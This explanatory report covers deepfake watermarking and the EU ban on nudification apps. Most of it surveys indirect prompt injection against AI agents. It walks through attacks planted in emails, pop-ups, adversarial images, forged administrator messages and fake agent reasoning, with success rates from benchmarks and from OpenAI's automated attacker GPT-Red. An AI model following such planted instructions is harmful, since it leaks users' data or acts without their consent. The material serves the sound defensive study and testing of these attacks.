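Some fakes will get past the checks, and many more will come from other companies' tools, so OpenAI also marks the images its generator makes. It attaches C2PA metadata, a standard record of a file's origin that other software can read, and adds an invisible watermark to the image itself. It also uses internal tools to help assess whether an image came from one of its products.

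The metadata is easy to lose, because a screenshot creates a new file without it and some websites strip it from uploads. A watermark in the pixels is more likely to survive. OpenAI calls its watermark robust but published no figures on how well it withstands cropping, compression or attempts to remove it.

A mark can be good evidence that a picture is artificial, but a picture without one could be a real photograph or come from a generator that adds no mark. Marks also do little for the victim of a sexual deepfake, who is humiliated whether or not viewers know the picture is fake. They are more useful against political fakes, where the damage depends mainly on people believing them. OpenAI acknowledges that there is no single solution.

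### The EU ban on "nudification" apps

Since 2 December 2026, EU law has prohibited AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. These systems are often called nudification apps because many of them turn photographs of clothed people into nude images. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) introduced the ban by amending the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

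The law applies to video and audio as well as pictures. It clearly covers a company whose product is meant for making this material, but it can also cover the provider of a general image generator. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the two conditions for this: the forbidden output must be a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without major technical changes, and the system must lack adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably. A business or other professional user breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

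According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which collects the EU legislators' explanations of their reasoning, adequate safeguards should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Examples include refusal training, prompt checks and content filters, all of which OpenAI uses in some form. Providers must also take account of foreseeable attempts to get around the safeguards, and correct the misuse they observe.

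The gaps in published test results therefore matter legally as well as scientifically. To demonstrate compliance, a provider would need to know how often its system produces sexual images of real people, and a detection rate that combines those images with violent ones is weak evidence of that. The recitals set no acceptable failure rate, so it is unclear whether a system that missed 4% of such images would pass.

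The nudification ban is also much narrower than the risk from deepfakes. It excludes partly nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts, and cartoonish or physically impossible bodies. It also doesn't cover a fabricated photograph of a politician accepting a bribe, although a separate duty in the AI Act requires generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form. Generators already on the market before 2 August 2026 had a grace period for that duty, which ended on the day the ban began.

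The largest companies have good reason to comply, because the maximum fine under the ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower, so a nudification business with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €140,000. Regulators may also find such a business hard to reach. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December, a day after the ban took effect, that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge enforcement, but the ban didn't take the sites offline by itself.

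EDRi, a European network of digital-rights organisations, objects to how the EU made the law. Its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) complained that legislators had rushed the new prohibitions and added them through the wrong process, when the AI Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list of banned practices. It also argued that other problems with the Act had still not received serious attention. The criticism of the process has some merit, but it doesn't show that this ban is too broad. The exceptions for consent, medical uses and clothing try-on apps suggest that legislators did consider over-blocking. Whether providers interpret those exceptions generously will depend partly on how regulators treat the first borderline cases.

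## How can text or an image on a screen take over an agent?

An attacker can take over an agent through indirect prompt injection, which means planting instructions in an email, web page, pop-up or image that the agent reads. In tests published in 2026, most models followed instructions in images less often than the same instructions in text. But attackers can close much of that gap by tailoring their images to a particular model.

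### An order in the inbox

Suppose Maria asks her email assistant to summarise this morning's messages. The assistant is a language model with two tools, one for reading mail and one for sending it.

1. The software that runs the assistant gives the model the developer's instructions, a list of the tools and Maria's request.
2. The model asks for the new messages, and the software adds them to the same stream of text.
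3. One message, from a stranger, orders the assistant to send this week's canteen menu to an outside address.
4. The model decides what to do next from everything in front of it. If it treats the stranger's sentence as part of its job, it calls the sending tool.
5. The software sends the menu, because a valid call looks the same whoever prompted it.
6. The model writes the summary, and Maria notices nothing odd.

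If the file held payroll data instead of a menu, the same six steps would be theft. Willison, a programmer who coined the term prompt injection, writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that such a theft needs private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. He advises users never to combine all three. If Maria's assistant could only read mail, the stranger could still spoil her summary but would find it much harder to get the menu. Removing the assistant's ability to send email may not be enough, though, because an agent that can load a web image or offer a clickable link can send data out as part of the web address.

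OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses a broader scheme in which the attacker needs a source, meaning a way to influence the agent, and a sink, meaning an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The scheme also covers attacks that steal nothing, such as tricking an agent into deleting files.

A malicious instruction can look like ordinary correspondence. OpenAI describes a 2025 email, reported by outside researchers, that posed as a routine note about staff restructuring and told the assistant it was authorised to submit an employee's details to an outside system. The attack worked in 50% of tests when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source about a new-employee process. The broad request probably helped, since following up whatever the emails suggested was arguably part of the task. OpenAI says that filters that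 classify incoming text as malicious or harmless usually miss messages like this, because detecting them is about as hard as detecting a lie.

### Why the model can't simply ignore orders in data

Ordinary software has a good solution to a similar problem. A customer might type a database command into the surname field of a web form. The programmer can ensure that the database never runs it by sending the real command and the surname separately.

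A language model does not separate instructions from data, David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C compares it to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its authority for them. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models inherently confusable, so he recommends limiting what they can do.

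Developers label each part of the text with a role, such as system, user or tool, and train models to give tool results no authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether a model's internal activity reflects those labels. They put identical passages under different labels and trained a classifier to identify the label from that activity. When they then put text that sounded like it came from a user under the tool label in four open models, the classifier gave it a 76–88% probability of being user text.

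This confusion also predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues tried 1,000 times to make an agent leak a file, keeping the command the same and varying the text around it. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered least strongly as user text and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly.

These results suggest that a model can resist familiar attacks without identifying who is speaking, because it may only recognise the attacks' wording. That would explain why a model does well on a fixed test but fails when the attacks are reworded. However, the probes covered only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the largest models may distinguish the roles better.

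Training helps. Anthropic exposes Claude to simulated web pages with planted instructions and rewards it for refusing to follow them, but still describes prompt injection as "far from a solved problem". Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI doubts anyone will ever fully solve it.

### What a screenshot adds

Maria's assistant received its mail as text. Many computer-use agents work from screenshots instead, and the web agents that *SnapGuard* (2026) describes never see the code behind the page. One screenshot can contain an advert, a chat message, an open document and a holiday photograph. A role label can mark the image as coming from the screen, but it can't show that the bank wrote one corner of it and a stranger wrote another.

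Anthropic says browsing makes the problem worse because any page, embedded document or advert could contain an instruction, and because an agent that obeys it can take many actions, including filling in forms, clicking buttons and downloading files.

Attackers sometimes write white text on a white background, which a person can't see but an agent that reads the underlying text can. An agent that sees only screenshots can't see the words either, so the attacker has to put something visible on the screen, where a user who is watching could notice it.

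An on-screen attack may contain no words. *AgentHijack* (2026) studies image patches, small areas of a page whose pixels an attacker has adjusted to steer the agent towards a chosen command. They are similar to the altered pictures used in jailbreaks. The study separately measures whether the model produces the attacker's text, whether that text becomes an action, and whether the action has the intended effect. An attack can fail at any of these stages, so a test that checks only the model's text may overstate the danger.

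### Fake shops, chats and inboxes

The best early evidence on screen-based attacks is *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, June 2025), a set of 306 test cases. The tests used working imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. An agent received an ordinary task, such as buying the cheapest glasses, and came across visible instructions from an attacker while doing it. These appeared in a pop-up on the shopping, travel and news sites, and in a message on Messenger and the email service. They directed the agent to leak private data, to do something unauthorised such as deleting a file, or both.

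Cao and colleagues ran each test three times and had three language models vote on whether the agent had completed the attacker's task. The vote matched human judgement 95% of the time. These are some of the success rates:

| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC News | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, whole computer | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, whole computer | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
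| Claude Sonnet 3.7, browser only | 100.0% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5, browser only | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |

The rates near 100% aren't good evidence about images, because the browser-only agents could also read the attacker's words as text in the page's code. Comparing the two Sonnet 3.7 rows doesn't isolate the effect of that access, since the whole-computer version had extra defences from Anthropic and faced different test cases. It did worse than the browser version on Messenger, but Messenger accounted for only about 23 of the 306 cases, so its rates are the least certain.

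An agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 96.67% of cases when the user asked it to reply to emails, compared with 16.67% when the user asked for a summary. An instruction to send something seems to fit naturally into a task that already involves sending things. Maria's assistant would therefore have been more likely to attempt the attacker's task if she had asked it to answer her email.

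Adding a warning about such attacks to the agents' instructions made no consistent difference. All these models are now old. Anthropic tested the later Claude Opus 4.5 in its browser extension with its own set of attacks and reported a success rate of 1.4% for the attacks.

### The same order in text and in a picture

GPT-4V once answered requests in pictures that it had refused in text, and VPI-Bench showed that instructions on a screen can hijack an agent. Neither result establishes that pictures make hijacking easier than text does, because neither shows how often a model obeys the same instruction in each form.

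In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) wrote 21 pairs of harmless instructions that a model couldn't follow together, such as to reply "HELLO" and to reply "GOODBYE". They gave each of six models one instruction from a pair as text and the other as a picture of text. All six favoured the text. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed it about twice as often as the picture, and Kimi-K2.6 about 300 times as often. The figure for Kimi is imprecise, because each model faced 420 of these conflicts and Kimi therefore followed the picture only about once.

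The models followed nearly every instruction when it was given alone, whether as text or in an image, so difficulty reading images doesn't explain the result. Zhang and colleagues think the cause is training, because models learn to follow instructions almost entirely from text, while pictures mostly appear in training as things to describe.

They tested this by training three open models on about 12,400 harmless instructions shown as images. Attacks through images then succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often, although the training had included no attacks. This is fairly good evidence that training affects the gap, but the experiment had no comparison models trained on the same instructions as text. Some of the increase could therefore have come from the models becoming more likely to follow instructions of any kind.

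To be useful, a computer-use agent has to act on what it sees, such as an instruction in a window to click "Next" to continue. Training a model to operate screens may therefore weaken whatever protection the gap provides.

Images alone also rarely succeeded in a test of attacks on a working agent. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, attacked an agent running GPT-5.2 during 100 Windows tasks. Attacks that combined text and images succeeded in 35% of tasks, text alone in 28% and images alone in 1%.

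The ranking is probably more reliable than the exact percentages, because Chen, Liu and colleagues say that the 35% matches their main Windows result, but the main result for the same agent is 13.0%. They also seem to have split combined attacks into their parts, and a fake dialog box designed to support a written message may do little without that message. The test is therefore better evidence that images can strengthen a text attack than that an image alone almost never works.

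### Turning untrusted text into pictures

Zhang and colleagues used the gap to build a defence. Their software, Pictionary, turns every outside document or tool result into an image of black type on a white page before the model sees it. The user's request and the developer's instructions remain text. With Pictionary, Maria's assistant would read her request as text but see the stranger's email only as an image.

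In tests of ten models against a fixed set of attacks, this defense never increased the share of attacks the models obeyed and usually reduced it a lot. GPT-5.4 mini went from obeying 75.0% of attacks hidden in documents to obeying none. In a test of agents that use several tools, the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 83.1% to 41.5%, which is still high.

Zhang and colleagues then tested the defence against adaptive attackers. Two automated systems searched for attacks that beat it, and seven professional red teamers spent 144 hours doing the same. The final test used every attack they had found on a set of banking tasks, and a task counted as lost if any attack worked on it.

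| Model | Outside content as text | Outside content as a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |

The defence helped three of the weaker models a lot and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite almost not at all. The two strongest models also gained little. The test had only about 45 combinations of task and attack goal, so their improvements amount to roughly one combination each.

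Haiku's 97.6% also depended on Zhang and colleagues telling it that it had enough information to act and shouldn't ask for clarification. Without that instruction, no attack succeeded in the reported trials, often because Haiku delayed payments when the details were unclear.

Using pictures also raised running costs by about 26% to 55%, and models copy text from them less accurately. Performance on customer-service tasks fell by only 0.9 to 2.1 points, but on a set of 100 programming problems GPT-5.4 mini fell from 66% to 56% and Haiku from 66% to 57%, while Kimi stayed at 65%. Editing code usually requires the model to quote the existing line exactly, so one misread character can make the edit fail. Haiku's rate of such failures rose from 0.8% to 37.4%, although it could often try again.

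Misreading might account for some of the apparent safety, since a payment to a miscopied account number counts as a failed attack. Zhang and colleagues checked this in the fixed test by counting botched attempts as successes too. This raised the attack success rates for pictures by at most 6.2 points, so misreading explains only a small part of the apparent safety.

Similarly, when software read the untrusted text aloud to GPT-Audio mini, the attack success rate fell from 27.3% to 1.3%.

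Pictionary does not protect an agent from an attack that is already an image, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. It turns text into an image, and an instruction in a screenshot or a scanned letter is already in that form. The defence could be useful for an email assistant that receives its messages as text, but it adds nothing for a computer-use agent that works only from screenshots.

### When the attacker designs the picture

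The gap is an average, and an attacker can look for exceptions. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested six models with the same instructions placed in text and in page images. The instructions told a model to add a marker to its answer, change the answer's format or replace the answer. Every model followed the first two kinds of instruction less often when they were in images. But the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B still replaced its answer in 77.96% of the image tests, compared with 98.73% of the text tests.

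Enlarging the type from size 20 to size 32 also raised Qwen's compliance with the replacement order by more than 25 points. A defender who turns documents into pictures can choose small type, but an attacker may control the type size on a web page. Liu and colleagues also found that when the order was to add a marker or change the format, letting the attacker try up to eight versions mostly closed the gap for Qwen and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but not for GPT-5-nano.

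In many failed attacks, the model could copy out the instruction and identify it as an instruction, but didn't follow it. Illegible text therefore can't be the only cause of the gap.

*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a paper from researchers at Berkeley and Meta, provides the strongest evidence that images alone can be dangerous. Existing image attacks succeeded at most 18% of the time against leading commercial models. The paper's own attack, which revised the image in response to the model's replies, got GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to make a harmful tool call at least 47% of the time. The user's request was realistic and unrelated to the attacker's goal. In a demonstration on a working agent, one image posted in a public chat channel got the agent to overwrite a trusted instruction file.

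In the defence test, the pooled attacks succeeded less often through pictures, at 16.7% against GPT-5.5 and 11.9% against Opus 4.7, but the tasks, goals and attacker's control were different. Zhang and colleagues' attackers could choose only the words, which the software then set in plain type, while Chen, Tsai and colleagues edited the image itself. With a screenshot, the attacker's control is somewhere between the two, because an attacker may control one advert or message but rarely the whole screen. The 47% also counts attacks that succeeded after repeated attempts, so an attacker who gets only one chance and can't see the agent's replies should expect to do worse.

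### Weaker refusals and weaker obedience

Images weaken a model's refusals but also make the model harder to hijack. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that refusing harmful content and obeying an instruction are separate behaviours, and both are weaker for images. If *o* is the probability that a model treats an order as something to carry out, and *r* is the probability that it then refuses because the content is harmful, the attack works with probability *o*(1 − *r*).

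The same picture can help a jailbreaker and hinder a hijacker, as an example with invented numbers shows. In a jailbreak, the user is asking for the answer, so *o* is close to 1 and the attacker mainly needs to lower *r*. If *r* is 90% for text and 60% for a picture, using the picture raises the chance of success from 10% to 40%. A hijacker must first get the agent to obey the order. If *o* is 50% for text and 5% for a picture, the same refusal rates give the hijacker a 5% chance of success with text and 2% with a picture.

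Many hijackings involve only actions that a model wouldn't normally refuse. Forwarding an email or opening a file is harmless when the user wants it, so *r* is close to zero and success depends almost entirely on *o*. Maria might well ask her assistant to send a canteen menu, so the assistant has no reason to refuse the task itself and has to detect that she didn't ask for it this time.

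## How often do attacks on agents succeed?

Published success rates for attacks on agents range from 0% to more than 90%, largely because test conditions differ. The best models have become much harder to hijack since early 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of the indirect attacks in OpenAI's own test. But the estimated success rate was 8.5% when an attacker could make 15 attempts using attacks collected from human red teamers.

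### The rates since 2025

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an early computer-use agent that worked in a web browser. It followed the planted instruction in 23% of OpenAI's 31 test scenarios, down from 62% before the company added protections. At that rate, an attacker who planted instructions on four or five pages could reasonably have expected one to work.

By the end of that year, the leading models resisted single attacks better but were still vulnerable to repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that strong attacks from Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Rival models had rates as high as 92%. In the browser, Anthropic cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4% by adding safeguards around the model.

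Results for the next version, Claude Opus 4.6, varied widely with the setting. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that none of 200 attack attempts in a coding environment succeeded, even without safeguards. On a graphical interface, with the model reasoning at length before it acted, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

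Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8, released in May, resisted injection less well than Opus 4.7 before safeguards were applied, as the blogger cozypet pointed out. Opus 5 followed in July. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 in three settings, with extended thinking on. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

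| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 4.8, safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 2.09% (15 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Computer use | 200 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 5.11% (8 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Browser | 10 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 0.08% (1 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

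The rows aren't directly comparable because the attackers differed. The coding and computer-use tests used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attack tool. For coding, Anthropic reused a version of Shade that had been adapted to older models, so the attacks were somewhat easier to resist than if it had been adapted to the new ones. For computer use, Shade worked directly on the test cases. Professional red teamers created the browser attacks, which reached the agent through screenshots or page text.

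The safeguards also differed. In coding and computer use, Anthropic added probes, which inspect what a tool returns and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction before the model acts on it. In the browser, it used auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions the model tries to take, so an attack has to get past both. Auto mode reduced successful attempts against Opus 4.8 from roughly 400 out of 1,290 to one. The probes helped much less in computer use. They made each attempt against Opus 4.8 slightly less likely to succeed, but attacks succeeded in eight scenarios with the probes and seven without, a difference that is probably due to chance.

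More capable models aren't necessarily harder to hijack. Without safeguards, browser attacks succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against Claude Mythos 5, from Anthropic's most powerful line, but in 0.93% against Claude Sonnet 5, which also did better than Opus 5. Extra reasoning doesn't reliably help either. It cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser.

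OpenAI's figures come from its own automated attacker, GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. In September, OpenAI reported that Astra failed on 0.01% of direct attacks and 0.21% of indirect ones, about an eighteenfold drop in indirect failures from Sol. The published results for both models omit the number of scenarios and any results from repeated attempts, so it is unclear whether Astra's indirect failures were scattered or came from a few weak spots.

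In another of OpenAI's tests, an agent doing a browsing task could reach a simulated message board filled with instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of samples. Astra interacted with the board in 27% of samples but never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to bring out bad behaviour, so the 52% is not an estimate of how Sol behaves in ordinary use. But the result does show that the 3.77% figure is a poor guide to how often an unfamiliar kind of attack would succeed.

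Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released later in September, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in its system card, with one weakness outside those tests, described below. Small models have often been weaker against injection, but Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, describes Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model the company released in October, as a clear improvement.

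Gemini 4 Argon, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are newer still, but they may not match or beat these rates. Opus 4.8 was easier to hijack than its predecessor, and OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models were worse at resisting jailbreaks than their predecessors.

### What 200 attempts can show

The 17.8% for Opus 4.6 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If every attempt independently had that chance, all 200 would fail with probability 0.822²⁰⁰, or about one in a hundred thousand trillion, so an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 200 attempts. The reported success rate within 200 attempts is 78.6%, so some scenarios must have been much easier to attack than others.

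Anthropic's computer-use test for Opus 5 has 14 scenarios. If the test for Opus 4.6 also had 14, the 78.6% figure without safeguards means attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios, and the 57.1% figure with safeguards means they succeeded in 8. All 200 attempts would then have failed in three scenarios without safeguards and in six with them. The average success rate across all 14 was 17.8%, so the average across the 11 where attacks succeeded without safeguards would be about 22.7%, provided the other three contributed almost nothing.

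More generally, each attempt on scenario *i* may have its own chance *pᵢ* of success. The share of scenarios broken after *k* attempts is then the average of 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ᵏ. Because (1 − *p*)ᵏ is convex, its average across scenarios is at least as large as its value at the average *p*. Using the average rate in the formula for equal odds therefore gives an upper bound on the share broken, and the true share falls further below that bound the more the weakness is concentrated in a few scenarios.

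The published results all behave this way:

| Model and test | Average success per attempt | Attempts | Expected with equal odds | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 10 | 97.7% | 62.8% |
| Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | 10 | 31.4% | 8.5% |
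| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |

At ten attempts, the results for Opus 4.5 look as if attacks were nearly equally likely to succeed in every scenario. The difference between scenarios only becomes obvious at a hundred attempts, when attacks have succeeded in all the weak scenarios and further attempts mostly fail against the strong ones, so a test with few attempts can easily miss it.

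Opus 5's browser failures were the most concentrated. Without safeguards, they all came from 11 scenarios, in which the attacker succeeded on about 43% of attempts. In the 13 coding scenarios where any attack succeeded, only about 1.7% of attempts did. The low average hides how much an attacker's chances depend on the scenario. An attacker who happens on one of the weak browser scenarios needs two or three tries, but may never succeed when starting from a typical one.

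A scenario in which 200 attempts all fail isn't necessarily safe, either. An attack with a 1.5% chance of working each time will fail 200 times in a row about 5% of the time. The same caveat applies to the coding result for Opus 4.6 if 200 was the total number of attempts. If the attacker had 200 attempts in each of many scenarios, as in the later coding test, the lack of any successful attacks is considerably stronger evidence.

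Anthropic calls its set-up, which allows 200 attempts, deliberately permissive, because a real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the target system and risks detection with each try. This is a fair point about an attack on one company, but it applies less to a command planted on a popular web page, which can reach thousands of agents with no further effort. Those encounters aren't independent attempts, though. The same words shown to the same model will tend to work nearly every time or hardly ever, so the encounters are closer to one attempt made on many agents at once.

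### One benchmark and two scores for Opus 5

Attack success rates from different companies' own tests can't be compared. The best common measure is a Gray Swan benchmark that grew out of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public contest to hijack agents. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 red teamers made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. Every model failed at least sometimes, even though contestants also had to keep the user from noticing, which ruled out attacks that end with the agent announcing what it has done.

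Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who wrote up the contest, include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as well as of the British and American government institutes. NIST, the US standards agency, describes the paper as a partnership with several AI labs. The companies that the benchmark ranks therefore helped make it. That is a reason for some caution, but as competitors they also have an interest in stopping one another from skewing the results.

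For the 2026 benchmark, contestants attacked agents in 28 new scenarios covering coding, computer use and other tools. They tried to extract private data, destroy data, compromise a system or move money. The organisers removed duplicates and kept attacks that worked on several models. Testers replay these attacks against a new model and estimate the chance of at least one success in 1, 10 or 15 attempts, averaged over the harmful actions attempted.

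Astra's 8.5% attack success rate at 15 attempts comes from a set of 1,810 attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate on the same set was 27.0%. That is about a threefold drop, far smaller than the eighteenfold drop on OpenAI's own test.

Opus 5 has two published scores at 15 attempts, 2.0% and 4.8%, probably because they come from different sets of attacks. Anthropic's 2.0% is based on 1,130 attacks from the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI's 4.8% is based on a larger set that adds attacks from an April round. Sol's score is also higher on the larger set, at 27.0% compared with 20.0% on the smaller one, which suggests that the April attacks were harder to resist. They were also newer, and contestants had had more time to learn what works.

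Safeguards could also affect the comparison. Anthropic tested the Claude models without safeguards, but tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have had their own. OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. If the 4.8% belongs to the larger set, Opus 5 was still ahead of Astra in September, but by much less than comparing 2.0% with 8.5% would suggest.

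On the smaller set, Opus 5 had the lowest attack success rate of any model tested. The rate was 2.6% for Mythos 5, 5.5% for Opus 4.8, and 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another company. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, a higher rate than fifteen attempts achieved against Opus 5. Anthropic cautions that its result for Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't directly comparable with the others, because that model was one of the targets in the contest that supplied the attacks.

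The choice of attacks can reverse a ranking. Attacks from the Gray Swan set succeeded more often against OpenAI's cheaper models, Terra (30.4%) and Luna (43.9%), than against Sol. But according to TechRepublic, GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded most often against Sol (3.77%), followed by Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%). The Gray Swan result probably deserves more weight, since its attacks came from outside OpenAI and the differences are much larger.

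### How OpenAI trains GPT-Red

Having people devise attacks is slow and expensive, and a model trained on a limited collection of them may learn to recognise only those attacks. OpenAI therefore trained a model to invent new ones. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an early use of this approach on the company's browser agent, and *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) explains the current version.

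GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5. OpenAI then trained it by self-play, in which an attacker and several defending models improve by competing. In each round, the system picks an ordinary agent task, a place where an outsider could plausibly plant an attack, and a goal such as sending a secret key to an outside address. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, and uses the result to revise it. It repeats this until it chooses a final version to submit.

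An automatic check then denies GPT-Red a reward if it cheated, for instance by changing part of the task that a real outsider couldn't reach. If the attack is valid, the defender continues its task from the point where the attack appears. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender obeys the planted instruction, and the defender earns one if it ignores the instruction and finishes its work. Training updates both models before the next round. As GPT-Red improves, the defender faces harder attacks, and once it learns to resist them, GPT-Red has to find new ones.

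Early in training, GPT-Red produced crude commands to ignore previous instructions. Later it learned to write text that imitates the defender's private reasoning. For example, a search result might contain what looks like the agent's own notes, including a made-up policy and a decision to run a certain command. The agent would then continue as if it had already done that reasoning. Ye and colleagues independently found this kind of attack, which fits their argument that models identify the speaker partly by how the text sounds.

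Wallace and colleagues initially had trouble getting varied attacks. An attacker trained against a single defender often settled on one narrow type. In an experiment with nine defenders, the attacker learned to look for each one's particular weaknesses, and attacks that worked on one defender didn't always work on the others.

GPT-Red has some advantages over a real attacker. It usually sees the user's latest request and the original content it may alter, and it can sometimes see the probability the defender assigned to each word of its response. But it may change only one tool result or a few unimportant files, which Wallace and colleagues intended as a realistic limit.

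### GPT-Red against people

Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with people by taking scenarios from Gray Swan's 2025 contest, removing the human attacks and asking GPT-Red to write its own against GPT-5.1. According to Alice, a security vendor, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for the human red teamers.

Much of the advantage seems to come from practising on the target. Ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack without testing it. It did much better when it could try its attacks on the defender and revise them, and GPT-Red did better still. In a different exercise with ten data-theft tasks, GPT-5.5 kept pace with GPT-Red on the easy tasks but stalled on the hard ones. So GPT-Red's training gave it an advantage beyond repeated attempts, mostly when an attack was hard to find.

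Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't show that people are redundant. People had already chosen the scenarios and goals. A person might also notice that an agent trusts calendar invitations from a former employee, and think of an attack that nobody had built a scenario for.

GPT-Red also attacked a real product, an AI agent called Vendy that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red had to make Vendy lower the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red sent the real agent a message with forged details suggesting that a trusted administrator had sent it, and achieved all three goals. The stakes were low, but the attack worked on a running business system that GPT-Red knew mainly from a description.

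### Attacks made as pictures

OpenAI also gave GPT-Red access to its image generator. In some training rounds, GPT-Red must submit its attack purely as a picture. If the defender is a computer-use agent looking at a web page, GPT-Red can redraw only a set area, such as a banner advert or a comment. If the defender retrieves a document, GPT-Red replaces it with a convincing scan that contains an extra instruction. The scan has to keep the facts the user needs, because the attack is invalid if the defender can't complete its task.

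In one example, the user's task involved a coffee receipt. GPT-Red generated a realistic receipt in the shop's style and included a web address for sending out data, printed as if it belonged there. A person glancing at the receipt might well not notice anything wrong.

Wallace and colleagues give no separate success rate for image attacks, and they say that GPT-Red has had less training on images than on text. The models that learn from it have presumably had less practice with images too. An agent that works from screenshots receives everything as images, so Astra's 99.79% may overstate how well it would resist an attacker who specialises in them.

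### When the sparring partner is also the examiner

OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to train its models and to test them, so a high score could mean that a model has become generally hard to hijack or only that it has learned to resist GPT-Red's attacks. Wallace and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities by withholding the strongest half of one set of attacks, whole datasets, and the entire field of agentic coding from training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these held-out attacks, which is well below 99% but far better than earlier models. This is good evidence that the training carries over to new situations.

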